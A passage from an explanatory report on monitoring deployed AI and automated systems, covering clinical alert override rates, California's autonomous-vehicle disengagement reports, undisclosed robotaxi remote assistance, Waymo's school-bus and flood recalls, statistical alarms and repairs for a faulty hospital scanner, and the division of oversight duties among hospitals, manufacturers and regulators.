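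People also reject advice that is right. In a trial with 50 doctors, those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on difficult written cases, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 92%. One explanation, which the researchers proposed but did not test, is that doctors dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. If so, counting those overrides would have made the model look worse than it was.

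### Warnings that people dismiss by habit

Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss warnings without proper attention because there are too many and most don't matter. It can be a reasonable response to a poor tool. In a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays, also described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 12% of the alerts were correct. A nurse who dismissed every alert unread would be right 88% of the time. Her override rate would be 100%, and it would stay there even if the model were improved so that 30% of its alerts were correct.

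*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of the mostly rule-based warnings that hospital software displays when a doctor prescribes a drug. Doctors overrode an average of 46.2% to 96.2% of these warnings, depending on the study. Reviewers, mostly pharmacists and doctors, then judged whether each override was appropriate for the patient.

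| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

The ranges are not fully reliable, since the review also lists a study in which only 12% of overrides of kidney alerts were appropriate. But they are wide enough to show that an override rate alone is a poor measure of alert quality. In one of the intensive care studies, doctors overrode about 87% of the interaction alerts, and reviewers judged none of those overrides appropriate. In another, doctors overrode about 92%, and reviewers judged 82% of the overrides appropriate.

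Some of that gap may come from the reviewers, because each study set its own criteria. Reviewers within a study usually agreed, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.97 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but people who apply the same strict criteria will agree whether or not the criteria are sensible. Even so, Poly and colleagues list an increase in adverse drug events from inappropriate overrides in all five studies that looked at harm to patients.

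### Reasons that explain little

If people gave a reason for each override, a team could separate overrides caused by faults from those made out of habit, but the recorded reasons can be missing or uninformative. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, the study of two Saudi hospitals, reports that doctors overrode 4.2 million alerts between June 2015 and December 2017, or 95.2% of the total. Of these overrides, 37.7% had no reason and another 43.4% had the reason "Physician Approved Override", which only restates that someone overrode the alert, so 81% were left unexplained.

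Doctors could also type a reason, and did so 13,461 times, but 68% of the entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". The contrast with the useful angry comments in Boston suggests that a text box works when people have something to say, but not when it delays their next task.

Two pharmacists checked 307 of the overrides against patients' records and judged 79% appropriate. For alerts about newly recorded drug allergies, they judged 43% appropriate. The researchers had sampled most types of alert in similar numbers, although warnings about duplicate drugs made up about 80% of all alerts. Weighting each type by its number of overrides raises the overall share of appropriate ones to about 87%. In a pilot with 92 alerts, which the researchers also used to develop their criteria, the share was 59%. The share judged appropriate evidently depends a good deal on the sample and the criteria.

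### An override that means "later"

Even a clear reason for an override may have nothing to do with an error. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, analysed an alert that recommended starting or increasing a blood-pressure drug for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. The alert had shown a benefit in a randomised trial across 15 primary care clinics. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 alerts and postponed another 14.6% to the next visit.

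To override the alert, a doctor had to pick a reason from a list of five:

| Reason | Overrides |
|---|---|
| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 |
| Will review chart | 188 |
| Will discuss with patient | 179 |
| Will order different dose | 11 |
| Other | 81 |

The three most common reasons account for 88% of the overrides, and all mean "not yet". The timing probably contributed, since the alert appeared as soon as the doctor opened the patient's record. One doctor wrote, "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT" (BPA is the software's name for such an alert). Other comments did report errors, such as "Does not have CKD" (chronic kidney disease).

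Doctors who saw the alert took a recommended action for 49.9% of their patients, compared with 34.6% for doctors who did not see it. Many of those who saw it evidently closed it and ordered the treatment later by another route, which the alert's log would not record as acceptance. A team that looked only at the override rate might therefore have switched the alert off.

Acceptance was ambiguous too, because doctors who clicked "accept" still had to sign the order. They signed only about a third of the orders for blood tests and none of the requests for a kidney specialist's opinion. In four cases, a doctor appears to have signed for a drug by mistake. Doctors could also postpone the alert without giving a reason, and Samal and colleagues suspect that some postponed it to avoid having to give one.

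### California's disengagement reports

Road vehicles provide the best-documented case of people reading too much into an override rate. From 2014, California required companies testing autonomous cars on public roads to report how many miles they drove and how often the car "disengaged". According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement meant that the autonomous mode was off because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take control at once.

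Journalists and analysts turned these counts into a ranking. Claims Journal (2020) reported that in 2019 Waymo drove 13,219 miles per disengagement, Cruise 12,221, Zoox about 1,700 and Apple about 118. Waymo and Cruise had the best figures of the four, but both dismissed the measure. Kyle Vogt of Cruise called it a "myth" that disengagements indicate whether a car is ready for commercial use.

The choice of roads alone can greatly change a car's disengagement rate. Suppose a car disengages every 1,000 miles in a city and every 20,000 miles on a freeway. A company that drives it 10,000 miles in the city can expect 10 disengagements, or one per 1,000 miles. If the company instead drives 1,000 miles in the city and 9,000 on the freeway, it can expect 1.45, or one per 6,900 miles. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted in Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*,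 pointed out that a company could drive easy freeway miles in California and do its real testing elsewhere. The California reports left out testing in other states, on private roads and in simulations.

A company could also look good by hardly testing. Tesla reported a single 12-mile trip in 2019, with no disengagements. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with one disengagement every four miles.

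Companies also counted different events. *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* describes how Waymo simulated what would have happened without the driver's intervention and left out cases in which the simulation showed no harm. No other company had published its method. Waymo's approach is reasonable because drivers should take over whenever they are in doubt, but it makes the count depend on the quality of the simulation.

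Chris Urmson, then head of the driverless-car company Aurora, raised a more serious objection in the same Claims Journal article. If the public judges a company by its disengagement rate, test drivers may feel pressure not to intervene. Radiologists could feel the same pressure in a hospital that counted every override against them or the tool. But Jim McPherson, a transport lawyer, found some of the companies' complaints disingenuous, because the companies did not adequately explain the circumstances of each disengagement.

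Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, trace such problems to four mismatches. The event may not measure the ability in question, and companies may have had different numbers of opportunities for it, operated in different conditions, or recorded it differently. The paper offers an argument and no new data, but its main distinction is useful. A figure can be good enough for monitoring one system and still be unfit for comparing two. For example, a company that keeps its routes and its instructions to drivers the same can learn something from a sudden rise in its own takeovers.

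### What replaced them

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that ended the disengagement reports. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports had not provided "meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine interventions. The legal definition was narrower and covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety. This mismatch may help explain why companies also differed on what to count.

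Companies now report other events:

- A test driver takes over because of a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the car from driving reliably.
- A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until a person drives it, on the spot or remotely. The report must include how long it stood there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.
- A car under a testing permit brakes hard on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. The rules define this as a deceleration of more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, with a loss of speed of at least 3 metres per second.
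- A car crashes, or a police officer issues a notice for a traffic violation.

Companies must also report their total miles, which lets readers calculate rates. Unlike the old reports, the new ones cover commercial service as well as testing, except in the case of hard braking. Hard braking is defined numerically, which leaves less room for interpretation than a driver's sense of danger. However, deciding what counts as a "system failure" still requires judgement, and total miles alone do not account for differences between city streets and freeways.

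The new reports also leave out some early warnings. A driver may take over because the car passes cyclists a little too closely, even though it hasn't malfunctioned or braked hard. One such takeover means little, but twenty on the same road after a software update would be worth investigating. Companies no longer have to include these takeovers in their public reports, so a company has to keep its own log of them.

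### Remote assistance that companies do not disclose

When a car has no driver, remote staff are the main source of human corrections. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies how often their staff intervene. All seven (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. They were more open about other matters, such as where the staff work, although Aurora and Tesla gave no figures for connection delay.

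Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* reports that Tesla argued the number would reveal trade secrets. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor quoted in the article, believes companies keep quiet because the number would show how limited their systems are. Nobody outside the companies can tell who is right without the data.

The number of remote staff gives only an upper limit on how often they help cars. Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), or at most 84 seconds of agent time per car per hour. If each request takes ten seconds, the agents could answer up to eight requests per car per hour, but the real number could be far lower.

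Disclosure would help only if companies also defined what they count. *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp*, an article in the Swedish trade magazine etn.se, reports that a Waymo car usually solves the problem before the agent answers, and that some requests only ask whether the cabin is clean. A count of requests would therefore be much higher than a count of corrections. The number of requests can also rise without any fault in the car. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, requests from Waymo's cars increased so sharply that they overwhelmed the remote staff, according to Thubron's *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*.

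A more informative report would count requests to remote agents, the agents' answers, and the answers that changed what the car did, each per mile and by type of road. It would also need to show whether the answers were correct, since a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it wrong information.

### How to make the rate more reliable

The choice of denominator also matters in hospitals. At the Saudi hospitals, a doctor who prescribed nine milligrams of the blood thinner warfarin had to combine tablets of different strengths, and the software could issue several duplicate-drug alerts for that one order. The software produced 323 alerts per 100 orders for inpatients and 38 for outpatients. A team that counts alerts gives orders that trigger several alerts far more weight than a team that counts orders with at least one override.

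Reason codes should be few and distinguish errors from delays. Four may be enough for the example hospital: "the tool is wrong", "correct but already known", "correct but not now" and "image unusable". The kidney alert had no code for a wrong recommendation, so doctors who disagreed had to choose "other" or a reason that did not quite fit. The list should not include a code such as "physician approved", because busy people will choose it.

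The team also needs an alarm for falling rates. If radiologists across the hospital began to catch 20% of errors instead of 60%, and the tool had not changed, daily overrides would fall from 30 to 14. A CUSUM chart that adds up shortfalls would detect this in about two days, with the same false-alarm rate as the chart for rising overrides. On scanner B alone, where overrides would fall from 1.5 a day to 0.7, detection would take about a month. Unlike a fault in one scanner, a change in radiologists' habits is therefore easier to see in the hospital total. If radiologists come to trust the tool slowly, the team has to compare the rate with a fixed earlier period, because a baseline that it updates every month will fall along with the rate.

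Such a chart still misses the case at the start of this section, in which errors rise while vigilance falls. To find it, the hospital has to check decisions that radiologists accepted. After the update, about 10% of the accepted decisions on scanner B are wrong, compared with 1.6% before. Suppose a second radiologist rereads 100 accepted scans without seeing the tool's result or the first reader's verdict, and finds 60% of the errors. If the hospital investigates whenever she finds at least four, it has about an 85% chance of finding the fault and a 2% chance of a false alarm. Rereading overridden scans in the same way shows how many overrides were mistakes.

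The second reader's skill may change over time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors. They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI before their centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without a control group, so other changes may explain the fall. The review suggests regular tests of unassisted skill, but calls for further study of them.

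Planted test cases measure vigilance directly. The hospital takes old scans with confirmed diagnoses, attaches a wrong decision to each, and mixes them into the normal workload. It has to remove them before they can affect anyone's care. If each of nine radiologists gets five such scans a week, they would catch, on average, 27 of the 45 at the usual rate of 60% but only 9 at 20%, a drop that chance alone would almost never produce.

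The result also allows the team to estimate the tool's error rate from the overrides. Solving the formula for e gives

e = (override rate − f) / (s − f)

With an override rate of 3% on scanner B and f at 0.6%, a catch rate of 60% implies that the tool is wrong on 4% of scans, while a catch rate of 20% implies 12%, which is the true figure after the update. The 45 test cases measure the catch rate only to within about six percentage points either way (one standard error), so the estimated error rate could easily fall between 9% and 18%. It will also be too low if radiologists spot the planted errors more easily than the ones scanner B produces, or look more carefully because they know someone is testing them.

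## What should follow an alarm, and how is a fix shown to work?

Four days after the software update, the example hospital has two alarms for scanner B, one from the tool's flags and one from the radiologists' overrides. Neither alarm shows the cause, and the right fix depends on it. For example, raising the threshold would do harm if the tool were working normally and a new radiologist were rejecting correct flags. Finding the cause can take days, so a second radiologist should read scanner B's scans in the meantime.

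### The order of diagnosis

The team can follow the data from the records to the people who use the results.

| Possible cause | Check | Result for scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| Data fault | Look for duplicate, missing or misassigned scans in the log | 50 scans a day, as usual, with no duplicates |
| Sensor | Read the maintenance log, measure the sharpness of the images, scan a phantom | A software update just before the flags rose, and sharper images since |
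| Subgroup | Compare other scanners, and compare this week's patients with last month's | Other scanners normal, same kinds of patients |
| Model | Replay stored inputs with known scores | Same scores as before |
| Human use | Count overrides per radiologist, and have someone reread the overridden scans blind | Most radiologists override more often, and the second reader usually agrees with them |

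The early checks take little effort, and the later ones rely on them. If the log had assigned another machine's scans to scanner B, every comparison between scanners would be wrong. The glitch at the Allegheny County hotline, which replaced some counts with zeros, was a similar data fault. A manager who looked only at the overrides there might have blamed them on distrust of the model and sent the staff for training.

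The team should finish checking the list even after it finds a likely cause, because two causes can occur at once. Suppose the update explains the extra flags, but a new radiologist accounts for half of the extra overrides. If the team repairs only the scanner, the override rate will stay high, and the team may wrongly conclude that the repair failed.

### Closer review, restrictions and repairs

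Closer review is the mildest response to an alarm. After the update, the tool makes 6 errors a day on scanner B, and the radiologists miss 1.8 of them. A second radiologist who catches 60% of those would reduce the missed errors to about 0.7 a day. This second review takes 50 extra readings a day, which few hospitals could keep up for long.

The hospital could also narrow the tool's operating conditions by switching it off for scanner B and keeping it for the other 950 scans. Similarly, the operator of a driverless car can keep it off freeways or out of heavy rain. Such a restriction is quick to apply, but it only helps if the team has identified the right subgroup and can recognise the excluded conditions in advance.

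Recalibration can mean adjusting the sensor until its readings match the true values again, or changing how the system interprets its scores. Since the update raised the scores on scanner B by 0.5 standard deviations, raising that scanner's threshold from 1.645 to 2.145 returns the flag rate to 5%. If the scores of scans with a tumour rose by the same amount, the tool still flags 80% of them, as it did before the update. But if the update raised only the scores of healthy scans, the tool now flags only 64% of scans with a tumour, even though the flag rate still returns to 5%. The team needs confirmed cancers to tell which happened. Scanner B images about 0.8 cancers a day, so collecting 30 takes more than five weeks, plus the wait for the last diagnoses.

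A rollback returns the scanner or the model to an earlier version whose performance the team already knows. Restoring scanner B's old software should remove the fault within a day, but it would also remove everything else in the update, such as a security fix. A rollback doesn't help when the problem comes from a change outside the scanner or model. The Mayo Clinic's alert about isolation precautions would have gone wrong in any version, because the hospital group had changed its rules on masks.

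### Retraining on human corrections

Retraining produces a new version of the model from additional data, which robot fleets can supply during normal work. When a warehouse robot is about to drop a package, a remote operator takes over and finishes the job, and the software stores the camera images with the operator's movements.

These recordings are useful because they start from situations that the robot reached through its own mistakes. The original training data may contain few such situations, since skilled operators rarely get into them when demonstrating a task. Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 picks a day and operators take over 500 times. If the developers added a day's picks to the training data with equal weight, the corrections would make up 0.5% of them and hardly affect the model. Counting each correction 20 times would raise that share to about 9%. The developers also have to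 remove the robot's actions in the seconds before each takeover, or mark them as actions to avoid, so that the robot doesn't learn to repeat the mistake. Operators tend to step in late, so the robot may learn to recover from a bad grip without learning to avoid it.

The same approach would be risky at the hospital. Of the 4.5 daily overrides on scanner B, 0.3 replace a correct decision, so about 7% of the corrections are wrong. The accepted decisions are a bigger problem, because if the developers treat them all as correct, the 1.8 errors that the radiologists miss each day enter the training data as right answers. Those are 30% of the tool's errors on that scanner, and probably the hardest for people to see. The override rate would then fall after retraining partly because the model had learned to make errors that radiologists miss. To avoid this, the developers need confirmed diagnoses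 for a random sample of the scans on which radiologists accepted the tool's decision.

Retraining on scanner B's new images also ties the model to one version of the scanner's software, so the hospital might have to retrain it after the next update. The developers should at least test the retrained model on the other scanners, because a change that improves results on 5% of the scans can worsen them on the rest.

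### When falling back costs more than the fault

The most severe response is to withdraw the system and have people or a simpler system do its work. This ends the system's errors but introduces the errors and costs of the fallback.

In a fifth simulation, deVadoss calculated when withdrawing a system is worthwhile. The system handles 2,000 consecutive tasks, and halfway through, its failure rate jumps from 2% to 8% or 20%. After an alarm, a fallback takes over for the rest of the run. The fallback fails on 1% of tasks, and each task it handles also adds a service penalty f, measured in failures. With f = 0.1, the penalty for ten tasks equals one failure. The table gives averages over 2,000 runs. The total loss is the number of failures plus the service penalties.

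| Failure rate after the fault | Failures without and with withdrawal | Service cost f | Total loss without withdrawal | Total loss with withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 100.2 and 84.1 | 0.06 | 100.2 | 97.9 |
| 8% | 100.2 and 84.1 | 0.08 | 100.2 | 102.5 |
| 20% | 219.9 and 40.6 | 0.15 | 219.9 | 182.2 |
| 20% | 219.9 and 40.6 | 0.20 | 219.9 | 229.4 |

Withdrawal always reduces failures, but it raises the total loss once the fallback becomes too expensive. The break-even point is easy to derive. Let p₁ be the system's failure rate after the fault and p₂ that of the fallback. Each task that the fallback takes over avoids p₁ − p₂ failures on average and costs f, so withdrawal pays only if

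f < p₁ − p₂

This limit is 0.19 for the large fault (0.20 − 0.01) and 0.07 for the small one. The small fault is also harder to detect. The monitor raised an alarm in only 45% of runs with the small fault, after an average of 490 tasks, but in every run with the large fault, after an average of 55.

deVadoss draws a conclusion for regulators. If they count only a system's failures, withdrawal always looks like an improvement, however much the fallback costs. The simulation has obvious limits, since it treats all failures as equally bad and assumes that the team knows f. Its withdrawal also lasts until the end of the run, whereas a real one could end with a repair.

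At the example hospital, the fallback is a radiologist who reads without the tool. Suppose she is wrong on 3% of scans. Before the update, the final result on scanner B was wrong for 2.2% of patients, counting both missed errors and mistaken overrides, so switching the tool off would have increased errors. After the update the figure is 4.2%, so switching it off avoids 1.2 wrong results per 100 scans. If reading without the tool takes five minutes longer per scan, avoiding each wrong result takes about seven hours of a radiologist's time, which is clearly worth it when that result would have been a missed cancer.

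### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a folding stop sign on the side of the bus. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car without a safety driver came out of a side street in Atlanta next to such a bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children getting off, and continued past the stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

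Waymo later explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting behind or beside a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on. The feature predated the release and, according to Waymo, had not led to this behaviour before. A test of the new predictions alone might therefore have found nothing wrong.

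Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing an increase in how often its cars passed school buses. On 30 October, a company safety committee approved a hotfix, an urgent change outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

The Austin school district in Texas had meanwhile documented 19 violations itself. The head of NHTSA's defects office cited them in an email to Waymo on 24 November (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). She asked whether Waymo had a fix and whether it would stop driving during school hours, as the district had requested. Five of the incidents occurred in November, after Waymo had told the district about software updates (Carrier Management, 2025). Some or all of the cars in those five incidents may not yet have received the hotfix.

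On 1 December, two weeks after the roll-out ended, a Waymo car was involved in another incident with a school bus that was loading pupils, according to a Reuters report in the AI Incident Database. Waymo announced a recall four days later but declined to suspend service around schools (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). The formal filing on 10 December covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault, the last from 14 November, and reported no collisions.

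Some of the violations may have had another cause. Schools in Atlanta had counted six since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), so some may have happened before the August release.

The best-documented event after the fix had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal board that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also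 passed the bus while it was stopped. The board has not yet determined a probable cause.

Austin's count had risen to 23 by the time the board opened its investigation on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether a recall had solved the problem. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Opening the query does not mean that NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

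### What would show that the fix worked

Most incidents could have happened after the remedy date even if the incident rate fell sharply, because the period after that date is much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the roll-out ended, and the query came almost twelve months later. If there were 10 incidents before that date and 15 after, the rate would have fallen from 5 a month to about 1.3.

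The numbers from Austin weakly support the same conclusion. The district counted 19 violations in roughly 13 weeks of school before its letter of 20 November and 4 more in about six weeks of school after it. If the rate had not changed, a split at least this favourable to Waymo would occur about 10% of the time. The hotfix may have made violations rarer, but the later cases show that it did not end them.

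Waymo's statement about citations could be strong evidence that the fix worked. The 12 citations it attributed to the fault fell within 51 days. Between the end of March and early November 2026, schools were open for roughly 138 days, counting weekends. At the old rate, Waymo would have received about 32 citations in that time. If it received none, the rule of three gives a new rate of at most about a tenth of the old one.

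That conclusion assumes that the cars met stopped school buses as often as before. If Waymo had sent fewer cars past schools or moved the fleet to other streets, citations would have fallen without any improvement in the software. A team therefore needs to know the number of encounters, n. With no recorded violations, the upper limit on the violation rate is about 3/n, or 1 in 1,000 for 3,000 encounters.

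Even this assumes that someone notices every violation. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that cameras on the buses record violations in Austin, while the reports from Atlanta depend on people who happen to be watching. If only a share c of violations is recorded, the limit rises to 3/(n × c). With 3,000 encounters and half of the violations unrecorded, it is 1 in 500. Waymo could avoid the problem by checking a random sample of its cars' recordings of encounters with school buses.

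NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December, asked for much of the data such an analysis requires. It asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which software version was running during each incident, and how Waymo had learned of the incident. Knowing the software version would allow a fairer comparison, because cars with and without the hotfix were driving on the same days during the roll-out. School holidays therefore could not explain a lower violation rate among the updated cars.

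Without encounter counts, people can reach opposite conclusions. Waymo's safety chief said the November update had made the cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school*, 2025). Koopman, an engineer who has worked on driverless-car safety for about 30 years, thinks their record was perhaps ten times worse, but he calls this a back-of-the-envelope estimate. Neither says how many encounters his claim is based on.

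A staged test is a poor substitute for such counts. An article on the website of the Oregon Legislature describes a four-hour test in which Waymo brought two cars and a school official supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," the official said. If the true rate were 1 violation per 1,000 encounters, a test with 200 encounters would find no violations 82% of the time. A quiet test area may also lack conditions that cause mistakes on the road, such as other drivers passing the bus first.

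The hotfix was meant to stop cars from driving on because they calculated that they were in a bus's way. On 12 January the car did wait, so the hotfix may have worked as intended, but the car still passed the bus. A company that counts only repeats of the original software error would miss this case, so the count should include every illegally passed bus, whatever the cause. Waymo would also need to watch for side effects, such as cars that now stay put when they really are blocking a bus.

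### Restrictions before a remedy

Waymo responded differently to a flood. On 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The floodwater swept it away, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. Since the sensors had detected the danger, the fault was in the decision to drive in.

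Waymo restricted its cars the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads with a high risk of flooding. It decided on a recall on 24 April and submitted the filing, which covered 3,791 vehicles, on 6 May, while it was still developing the final remedy. In the school-bus case, Waymo kept its cars on the road around schools while it developed and installed the software.

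The amount of service lost to the fallback may explain part of the difference. Floods are rare, whereas Austin wanted Waymo off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, more than eight hours a day. If, for example, 1 trip in 50 meets a stopped school bus and the car illegally passes the bus in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, a ban during school hours would cancel 50,000 trips for each violation it prevented. Koopman suggests narrower measures, such as using online bus-tracking software to avoid the buses, or putting safety drivers in the cars. If avoiding the buses affected only the trips that would have met one, it would change 1,000 trips per violation prevented and cancel few or none of them.

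Restrictions meant to keep cars out of floodwater also cause problems that a count of flooded cars would not include. In early May, a Waymo car blocked a lane in Austin because of water on the road, while drivers in the next lane got through without trouble, according to witnesses cited by FOX 7 Austin.

A restriction also needs a rule for when to lift it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six Waymo cars that drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix between 11 and 19 April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began to return to the freeways on 25 June. Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis,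 and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that Waymo recalled 4,488 cars in November after cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, this time without a finished remedy.

An operator can reduce this risk by lifting a restriction in stages. It could start with a few cars on a few freeways, count the construction zones they drive through, and add more cars only when the estimated upper limit on the failure rate is low enough. If the cars drove through 100 zones without an error, that limit would be about 3%.

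### The repair of scanner B

Suppose the manufacturer restores scanner B's old software on day 5. By the next day, the hospital can measure whether the images are as sharp as they were before the update. If they are, that confirms the rollback took effect, but the team also needs evidence about the tool's decisions.

Overrides can provide some evidence within days that a repair worked. Staff normally override the scanner 6 times in four days, and they overrode it 18 times in four days with the fault. If the hospital accepts the repair after at most 10 overrides in four days, a complete repair passes 96% of the time and a useless one 3%. But a repair that removes only half of the extra overrides still passes 35% of the time. If the hospital instead waits 12 days and accepts at most 26 overrides, that partial repair passes about 5% of the time and a complete one 97%.

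To judge a repair, the team has to compare the count afterwards with the scanner's usual rate, not with the days that triggered the alarm. If the alarm was due to chance, the count will probably fall whatever the team does, and a useless repair will seem to have worked. When several scanners have the same fault, the team can repair half of them first and use the others for comparison, as long as a second radiologist reads the scans from the unrepaired ones.

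Overrides may also fall because the radiologists hear of the repair and check scans from that scanner less carefully. The hospital should therefore wait for the diagnoses of the first 200 scans after the repair, which are complete on about day 39. A tool that works normally makes about 8 errors in 200 scans, and one that is still faulty makes about 24. If the hospital allows at most 15 errors, a repair that changed nothing has about a 3% chance of passing.

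## Who has to monitor, and who holds the data?

Three organisations hold the evidence about scanner B. The scanner's manufacturer knows what its update changed. The tool's manufacturer knows how the model works and may see its scores at hundreds of hospitals, but may never learn that one scanner runs new software. The hospital, as the deployer, has the maintenance log, the overrides and the diagnoses, but usually can't inspect the model.

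The table shows which of the four signals the hospital and the tool's manufacturer each hold when the tool sends data to the manufacturer. If the tool runs only on the hospital's computers, the manufacturer gets none of this data unless the hospital shares it.

| Signal | Manufacturer alone | Deployer alone | What they need to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input signal | The distribution of images at every connected site | Maintenance log, phantom tests, its own images | The device and software version behind each image, and a reference set from the training data |
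| Decision signal | Scores and flags at every connected site | Flags at its own site, often without the raw scores | Raw scores |
| Override | Little or nothing | Overrides by scanner, ward and radiologist | Numbers of overrides and of reviewed decisions |
| Outcome signal | Little or nothing | Diagnoses, except for patients who go elsewhere | Enough confirmed cases to test rare conditions |

Sharing data matters most for small hospitals. Suppose a hospital has one scanner that takes 10 scans a day, and the same update raises its override rate from 3% to 9%. With the same CUSUM limit as before, the hospital's chart would take about three weeks to raise an alarm. If five such hospitals sent their counts to the manufacturer, the combined chart would take about five days.

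The counts need to include the device's software version. If the manufacturer only averaged overrides across all its customers, a fault on 5% of their scanners would be as hard to see as scanner B's was in the hospital total. One line a week is enough, such as "software version 7.1, 350 scans, 44 flags, 32 overrides", and it contains no images or names. The platform that Luis and colleagues tested on chest X-rays shared summary figures in a similar way.

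The data is divided differently for driverless taxis. Waymo develops the driving software and runs the service, so it holds the inputs, the decisions and the remote staff's corrections. Outsiders may hold some of the outcome data, as in Austin, where cameras on the school buses recorded the violations.

### Who does what inside a hospital

A hospital that holds the data still has to decide who reviews them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* divides oversight into three layers and works through the example of software that checks head CT scans for bleeding and strokes.

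| Layer | Who | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist who reads the scan | Ignore or override an output, get a second opinion |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety and quality teams, system designers | Review clusters of overrides, restrict or suspend the tool, order retraining |
| Compliance | Compliance officers and regulators | Check the legal and contractual duties, demand corrections, withdraw approval |

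The layers describe roles, so one person can have several. A radiologist who overrides the tool and then reports a pattern to the safety team acts in the first layer and supplies evidence to the second. In the example, after a pattern emerges, a governance committee may limit the tool to certain patients, while the clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions, informs the digital health team and reports to the vendor.

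At the example hospital, the safety team would have to notice the extra overrides on scanner B. The framework permits monthly reviews, but a monthly review could come weeks after the CUSUM chart's alarm, so an alarm should also be able to trigger a review.

The framework came out of a research seminar in 2025. Its contributors applied it on paper to radiology, air traffic control, insulin delivery and hiring, but have not measured whether it reduces harm. The exercise exposed weaknesses in the arrangements it described. In the hiring example, two people had formal responsibility for oversight, and each might have left the work to the other. The constraints listed in the radiology example are limited resources, poor IT infrastructure and dependence on the vendor. Dependence on the vendor is serious for a hospital that can suspend a tool but cannot get the raw scores it needs to find out what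 went wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm creates only an illusion of control.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, imposes its main duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body. The Act calls the manufacturer a "provider". Five of its articles divide up the work of monitoring:

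| Article | Who has the duty | Main content |
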